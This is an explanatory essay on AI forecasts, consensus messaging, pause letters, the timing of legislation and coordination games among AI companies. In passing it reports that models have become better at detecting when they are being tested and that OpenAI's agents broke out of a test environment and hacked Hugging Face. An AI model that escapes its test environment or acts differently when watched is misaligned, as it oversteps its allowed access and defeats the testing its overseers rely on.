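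Researchers have tested warnings about catastrophe mainly for their effect on worry. In three experiments, Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) showed 10,800 people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Respondents were much more concerned about present harms than about existential ones, and reading about catastrophe did not reduce their concern about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for their potential to mobilise the public. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. People can believe a message without being mobilised by it, so this result is weak evidence about what they expect.

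Specialists are no easier to persuade with a short text. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), people with training or work experience in machine learning rated their agreement with statements before and after a brief reading. None of the readings changed their beliefs significantly. Months of argument in the XPT changed participants' beliefs little more.

### Telling people that scientists agree

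The best-tested way of using expert opinion to change public opinion comes from research on climate change. Many people underestimate how much climate scientists agree, so researchers tell them that about 97% of those scientists accept that humans are causing climate change. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* sets out Sander van der Linden and colleagues' gateway belief model, in which this message first raises people's estimate of scientific agreement. The higher estimate makes them more inclined to believe that climate change is real, human-caused and worrying, and those beliefs in turn raise support for public action.

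The first step, raising people's estimates of how much scientists agree, works well. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* compared 3,488 people who saw the message with 3,512 who did not. The message raised perceived consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, which put the average reader above about 68% of the comparison group. It affected belief and worry far less, by around a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and did not directly raise support for public action.

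Small links multiply into a very small chain. Suppose the message raises perceived consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, each standard deviation of perceived consensus raises belief by 0.2, and each standard deviation of belief raises policy support by 0.3. The effect on policy support is then

0.47 × 0.2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.03 standard deviations.

An experiment would need about 20,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that. Researchers can therefore report a significant indirect effect on support even when people who saw the message support action no more than those who didn't. Dan Kahan, a Yale scholar of risk perception, made this objection to the original experiment in 2017. The indirect estimate could also be biased, because experimenters randomise who sees the message but not who believes it. People already inclined to worry about the climate may accept the 97% figure more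 readily, which would make perceived consensus look more influential than it is.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* applies the model to AI. In its two experiments, messages about scientific agreement increased perceived consensus, which in turn increased favourable beliefs, hope and support for AI research. The effects on beliefs, hope and support were indirect, so the same objection applies. The messages were also favourable to AI, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a warning or an early date would work the same way.

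A more basic problem with a consensus message about AI timelines is that there is no consensus to report. Researchers' answers to AI Impacts' 2023 survey varied very widely. An honest message would have to say that experts disagree, and none of the AI experiments above tested such a message. Climate research hints at how people might respond. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* reviews studies in which sceptical material, or news reports that gave sceptics disproportionate space, lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement. Such coverage misleads readers about climate change, but presenting experts as divided would often be accurate for AI timelines.

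Experts agree more about whether AI will outdo people at most cognitive work than about when it will. Even the sceptics in the 2023 follow-up to the XPT thought it very probably would by 2100. A campaigner could truthfully publicise that agreement, but people couldn't use it to decide whether to prepare for 2028 or 2080.

Readers would also have to judge how far to trust the agreement. *The gateway (mis)belief model* describes the mental shortcut behind these messages as "consensus implies correctness". That rule is reasonable when scientists have reached the same answer from thermometers, ice cores and satellites, but less so for AI forecasters, who share much of their evidence and often defer to one another.

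## How forecasts and perceived consensus enter the debate about a pause

Three widely signed statements have shaped the debate about pausing AI, and the people who signed them asked for quite different things.

| Date | What the signatories wanted | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A halt of at least six months to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 30,000 people, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk |
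| October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely, and strong public support | More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates |
| July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development | 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Dario Amodei |

The Future of Life Institute organised the first two. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* describes the 2023 request as an immediate halt. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the request covered neither all AI research nor products already on the market. Six months later, the institute counted 30,000 signatures in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), but the companies had not paused. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the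 institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop them, because their executives were locked in a "race to the bottom".

The 2025 statement drew a much more varied group of signatories. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. AI Safety Newsletter called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

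By September 2026 the idea of a pause had reached Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could spend up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives the bill little chance of passing in a Republican Congress. A milder bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model poses a catastrophic risk.

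When a ban on superintelligence would start to apply depends on how superintelligence is defined. The 2025 statement concerned AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that the bill covers any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A lawyer could argue that some current models already meet this definition.

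President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His government was nevertheless talking with China about a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

### How much warning a forecast gives

The case for acting early starts with how slowly legislatures act. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He worries that even the government's new interest in AI is at least a year behind the technology.

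Suppose a law takes 18 months to pass and come into force. If time horizons double every *d* months, they will meanwhile grow by a factor of

2^(18/*d*).

If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every seven months, roughly the pace of 2019 to 2025, it will grow about 6-fold between when legislators begin work on a law and when the law takes effect. With a doubling time of four months, it will grow about 23-fold. If the best AI can handle three-hour tasks when legislators begin, it will handle tasks of about 18 hours in the slower case and 68 hours in the faster one by the time the law takes effect.

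Legislators who underestimate the pace will also get the timing wrong. Suppose they assume that the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, and they spend 18 months making rules for AI that can do 18 hours of work. If the true doubling time is four months, that AI will arrive after about ten months, nearly eight months before the rules. To have rules in force before AI can do a 40-hour week of work, legislators would have to start writing them when it can do 6.7 hours if the doubling time is seven months, but only 1.8 hours if it is four months, when the need for a law is much harder to see.

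Policymakers also receive evidence late. In February, the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), which governments commissioned to inform such decisions, found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By May, METR had measured an 80% time horizon of three hours. "Reliably" may have meant a success rate above 80%, but an official who relied on the February figure would still have started with outdated evidence, and passing a law would have added further delay.

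All of this supports early action only if the law is useful when it takes effect. Amodei concedes that a law in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the main dangers, because nobody knew what form they would take. Anthropic supported only transparency rules at the time. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive data.

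### When the alarm is false

People lose some credibility when their warnings don't come true, even if the warnings were reasonable. If a researcher warns of five independent dangers and gives each a 10% chance, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of them happens. She will then look like an alarmist, although her forecasts may have been well calibrated. Campaigners who drop the "10%" to get more attention make this worse.

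A needless pause would also delay benefits. LEAP's experts, for example, expected far fewer deaths from three major infectious diseases in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. Amodei wants drug regulators to move faster for this reason, though he also wants stricter rules on AI.

How accurate a forecast has to be depends on the stakes. Suppose a pause costs 1 unit, a catastrophe would cost 1,000, and the pause would halve the risk of one. The pause is then worthwhile if the risk is above

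1 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.2%.

The XPT's superforecasters ended with a median forecast of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, and its AI experts ended with 3%, so both groups should support this pause. If the pause would cut the risk by only a tenth, the threshold for supporting it rises to 1%, and only the AI experts should still support it. These costs are invented, but the example shows why people who argue about the probability of catastrophe may need to argue instead about whether a pause would work.

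Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that it made no difference whether people put the risk at 10% or 0.1%, since neither was acceptable, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. But he asked for shared testing standards and fast reporting of incidents, which are far less demanding than a halt.

Governments could avoid relying on a predicted date by passing a law now that applies only when AI reaches a stated ability. If progress is slow, the law does nothing for years and costs little. But it works only if tests detect that ability, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at detecting when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

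Another objection is that AI will improve quickly but its effects will follow more slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm. Two of them set out the underlying view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which treats AI as a transformative but "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet.

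The record on employment supports them. Their argument is weaker for deliberate misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay from the same newsletter, acknowledges this but argues that defenders can use AI too, and that restricting companies is more onerous and less effective than preparing society. Accidents during development are even harder to fit into the argument, because they don't depend on customers adopting the system. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face.

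The warning-time argument is strongest for harms that could come from inside an AI company or from a small group of attackers. It gives much less reason to act quickly on job losses, whose size and speed forecasters have tended to overestimate.

### Signatures as evidence

When people can't judge a technical question, the number and standing of those who have signed a letter may persuade them, an effect psychologists call social proof. A list of signatures is an unusually poor measure of expert opinion because it doesn't show how many people saw the statement or how many of them disagreed. If organisers asked 2,000 employees and 1,171 signed, most supported the statement, but if 50,000 saw it, the same number of signatures would represent only about 2%.

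People deciding whether to sign *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement, can see who signed before them. Its website displays a running total and lists chief scientists and company founders first. Information cascades can form when people choose between two options after seeing others' choices, but that doesn't mean one formed here. Many signatories had seen unreleased models, and 76 published their own comments.

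Some signed the statement to influence others. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A letter can help create common knowledge even if it contains no new evidence about AI, because a researcher who thought she was alone in worrying learns that others worry too.

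Anonymous signatures help a little to separate private conviction from public display, because anonymous signers get no public credit. In akrolsmir's copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list (2026), made on July 28, 267 of the 1,134 signatories had withheld their names. They may have feared their employers, and others who agreed may have been afraid to sign even anonymously.

Readers can also mistake what a group has agreed on. The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* described the July statement as a call for the US government to help slow the release of advanced models. But the signatories requested tools for a possible slowdown, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one. A reader who added the July names to those of 2023 and 2025 would infer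 a consensus that doesn't exist.

The 2025 statement gives consensus an even larger role by making it a condition for lifting the ban. Somebody would have to decide whose agreement counts. If a panel needed 90% agreement and an eighth of its members thought no superintelligence could ever be safe, the ban would be permanent whatever the evidence. A panel drawn mostly from AI companies might reach 90% too easily, with members reassured by each other's confidence.

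Critics of a pause can argue that social influence helps explain why its supporters agree. Clarke's survey suggested that safety advocates with short timelines read and defer to one another, so their agreement may owe more to their friends than to evidence. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to sceptics. The XPT's superforecasters discussed the questions among themselves during one stage of the tournament, and academics who expect slow progress mostly work with other academics. Social influence also doesn't show that either group is wrong, because people can adopt correct beliefs from their friends.

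A member of such a circle can give outsiders more evidence by disagreeing with the consensus than by repeating it. Suppose almost everybody in the circle expects AGI soon, and a member would say "soon" 90% of the time if AGI is near and 80% of the time if it isn't. If she says "soon", an outsider who thought there was a 50% chance that AGI is near should move only to 53%. If she says "not soon", which she would do 10% of the time if AGI is near and 20% if it isn't, the outsider should drop to 33%. In a circle of sceptics, the stronger evidence would come from a member who starts to worry.

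By this test, Kokotajlo's 2025 move to later dates gave outsiders more information than another early date would have. Altman's support for pacing was also informative, coming from someone whom Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a leading proponent of faster AI development. But his commercial motives make his case less clear. A leading company may gain from rules that hold back its rivals, and people have often dismissed executives' warnings as advertising for how powerful their products are.

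People's claims about what their colleagues believe deserve particular caution. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Some do hold such views, including Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Sanders bill and called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. But Coxon was describing a whole industry from inside one part of it, and researchers have misjudged their own field's opinions before.

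### Each company waiting for the others

A company that wants to slow down may still race if it expects its rivals to. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, note that coordination can fail even when everyone agrees on the problem. Company leaders have made a series of statements about when they would slow:

| Date | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI's charter | If a safety-conscious project with similar values comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and assist it |
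| June 4, 2026 | Anthropic | It would be good for the world to have the option of a coordinated, verified pause |
| July 28, 2026 | OpenAI | AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it |
| July 28, 2026 | Altman | The industry may have to slow down, without collusion or "regulatory capture" |
| September 12, 2026 | Amodei | The industry must slow down, and Anthropic will take the first step alone by giving outside evaluators permanent access |
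| September 23, 2026 | Altman and Amodei, at the UN | Each company will slow down if safety requires it |

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the charter, and CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes OpenAI's July statement. Anthropic's June proposal comes closest to "we will slow if they do". According to Felstead (2026), it depended on systems that could verify what other companies were doing. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, report that Anthropic wanted governments and developers to decide together when to slow.

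Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds large models, answered Amodei's September call with "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. Neither statement commits a company to a date or a limit. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training" and that progress would still seem fast. Outsiders would therefore find it hard to tell whether anyone had slowed. Sanders' office complained that companies had taken no meaningful steps to back up their earlier statements about pausing.

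Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but the leaders' statements describe a different game, and the difference determines whether beliefs about rivals matter. Suppose a company values the possible outcomes like this:

- Both it and its rival slow down: 4.
- It races while the rival slows: 3.
- Both race: 2.
- It slows while the rival races: 0.

If a company thinks its rival will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 2 + *p*. The company should therefore slow if *p* is above two-thirds. If it puts *p* at 50%, it will race. If it then hears something convincing and raises its estimate to 70%, it will slow, even though its preferences haven't changed.

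In a true prisoner's dilemma, racing alone would be the best outcome, worth, say, 5. Racing would then be worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from pausing whatever the company believes about its rivals, so only an enforceable rule could change its choice. Leaders have an obvious reason to describe their motives in the more flattering way. Axios reports that about a third of US wealth depends on stocks tied to AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

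With more than two companies, sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model is a better guide. In it, each member of a group acts once a certain number of others have. If five AI companies would slow down only after 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 others have, respectively, none will go first. All five will therefore race, and an observer would probably conclude that none of them wants to slow down.

Now suppose a government forces a sixth company to slow. The company that needed one other to slow first follows, making two. The two companies that needed two others then join, making four, which is enough for the last two. All six have slowed, although the government constrained only one and nobody changed their mind about AI.

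The five would stay slow if the government later stopped forcing the sixth to slow, because even the most demanding company would still see four others going slowly. So the same companies can get stuck either racing or going slowly, depending on how they began. But if the most willing company had needed two others instead of one, forcing the sixth to slow would not have led any other company to slow.

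Nobody knows the real thresholds. Some American companies may refuse to slow unless Chinese companies do, and a US law can't force Chinese companies to slow. Companies also need to see that the others have slowed, which is why Anthropic stressed verification. Earlier in 2026 the US government temporarily blocked the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but this delayed products rather than research, so it is weak evidence about whether rivals would follow a real slowdown.

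The five companies could solve their problem without a sixth by signing an agreement to slow down together. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal published by GovAI, includes versions of this. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities and pause if they found any, whether voluntarily under public pressure, by mutual agreement, through a shared auditor, or because the law required it. Competition law may forbid an agreement among rivals. Felstead shares this worry, and Altman's remark about collusion suggests that companies take it seriously. A legal requirement would avoid that problem but would need a government willing to impose it.

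Bengio told the Security Council that governments should not accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race. "The race is not a law of nature," he said. "It is the product of choices." Trump told the UN that the United States was leading China "by a lot", which also leaves room for choice, because a country with a large lead can give up some of it for safety. But he concluded that America should keep its lead by not holding AI back.

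### Forecasts as targets

Some forecasts may help bring about what they predict, and the usual example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. The industry kept close to that pace for decades, partly because chipmakers and their suppliers planned for it in shared roadmaps. A company that expected its competitors to meet the schedule had to meet it too.

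*AI 2027* could work the same way. Staff at an AI company who see people comparing the company's progress with the scenario may start to treat the scenario's dates as the normal pace and feel behind when they miss one. This could happen even if they don't want the scenario's outcome, which in one version is human extinction, and even if only a few executives have read a summary.

There is very little evidence that forecasts such as *AI 2027* make AI companies move faster. There is no public record of a company changing its plans because of *AI 2027*, and people who worry about this effect argue mainly from Moore's law and from how social pressure works in general. A target speeds up people who would otherwise have relaxed, but AI companies were already competing as hard as they could and have shown little sign of relaxing since the release of ChatGPT.

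The scenario's record is slight evidence against the idea that companies have been following it. If they had been, the measures it mentions should have stayed close to its schedule, as chips stayed close to Moore's law. Instead, Lifland and Kokotajlo found some slightly ahead of schedule and others far behind. Companies might have aimed only at the scenario's larger milestones, such as automating AI research, but they had reasons to want those before anybody wrote about them.

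A company's forecast of its own progress can also be a plan. OpenAI's target date for its automated research intern was both, so it gave outsiders little independent evidence about how fast AI would progress if the company chose to go slower.

Forecasts can also make a pause seem pointless by making progress look inevitable. Part of the trouble is that a published probability usually combines worlds with a pause and worlds without one. Take a forecaster who thinks AGI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody intervenes and a 20% chance if governments agree on a pause. She gives such an agreement a 10% chance, so her overall forecast is

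0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65.

A reader who sees only "65% by 2030" may conclude that AGI is coming whatever anyone does, even if the forecaster believes a pause would reduce the chance by 50 percentage points. Reporting separate forecasts with and without a pause would prevent this misunderstanding. The AI Futures team did something close to this in November 2026, when it made its forecast conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development.

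A forecast can also help prevent the outcome it predicts. If governments act on an alarming forecast and the danger never arrives, the forecast will look like a false alarm. Scoring it fairly would require knowing what would have happened if they had not acted.

### Does expecting faster progress go with wanting a pause?

Expecting AGI soon could make people more or less likely to support a pause. Many campaigners assume that people will support one once they realise how fast AI is moving. But someone who expects AGI in two years may want to make sure her own country builds it first, or may be impatient for new medicines. Someone who expects it in 2060 may think a pause is unnecessary but would have few downsides.

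Polls show broad public support for restraint. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation. Only 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Hardin quotes Tegmark as concluding from such results that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the results, because the 95% apparently includes everyone who didn't choose the status quo, some of whom may have had no opinion.

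The same poll found that about half of Americans expected superhuman AI within five years, but the published totals don't show whether those were the people who wanted to wait. In the closest experiment, by Menon and Zhang, reading forecasts of automation did not change people's views on job-related policies, but Menon and Zhang didn't ask about a pause in AI development.

The best available comparison among experts concerns economic policy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but the groups wanted different policies. Only 13.7% of economists supported a job guarantee and 37.4% a universal basic income, while the public favoured both. Experts disagreed about AI's long-run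 economic effects mainly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how soon it would exist.

If opinions about a pause work similarly, changing when people expect powerful AI to arrive would shift those opinions less than changing what they expect it to do. The 2023 follow-up to the XPT offers similar evidence. Its sceptics and its worried participants almost agreed that AI would surpass people at most cognitive work by 2100, but the sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe was 0.12% and the worried group's was 20%.

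The July statement provides some evidence for the campaigners' view. Stephanie Chan, a researcher at Google, wrote that progress kept surprising her even as she updated her predictions, and her colleague Matthew Rahtz called the recent pace "a shock". Both also expressed support for coordination. But only people who signed the petition could comment on it, so the comments leave out any colleagues who were just as surprised but wanted to go faster. Four days after Amodei's September call, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported a split over a coordinated slowdown.

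Comparing whole groups can reverse the apparent relationship between expecting fast AI progress and supporting a pause. Suppose 30% of the public expects fast progress, and that 80% of those people and 60% of the rest support a pause, or 66% overall. Suppose also that 80% of AI engineers expect fast progress, and that 50% of those engineers and 30% of the rest support a pause, or 46% overall. The engineers are more likely than the public to expect fast progress and less likely to support a pause, although within each group the people who expect fast progress are 20 percentage points more likely to support one.

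To find out whether people become more supportive of a pause when their timelines shorten, researchers would have to ask the same people about both. LEAP already records its panelists' timelines several times a year, so its organisers could add a question about a pause. They would learn most by asking it just before and just after a surprise like METR's November report, and by asking panelists separately whether they would want their own country to pause alone or only if others did too.
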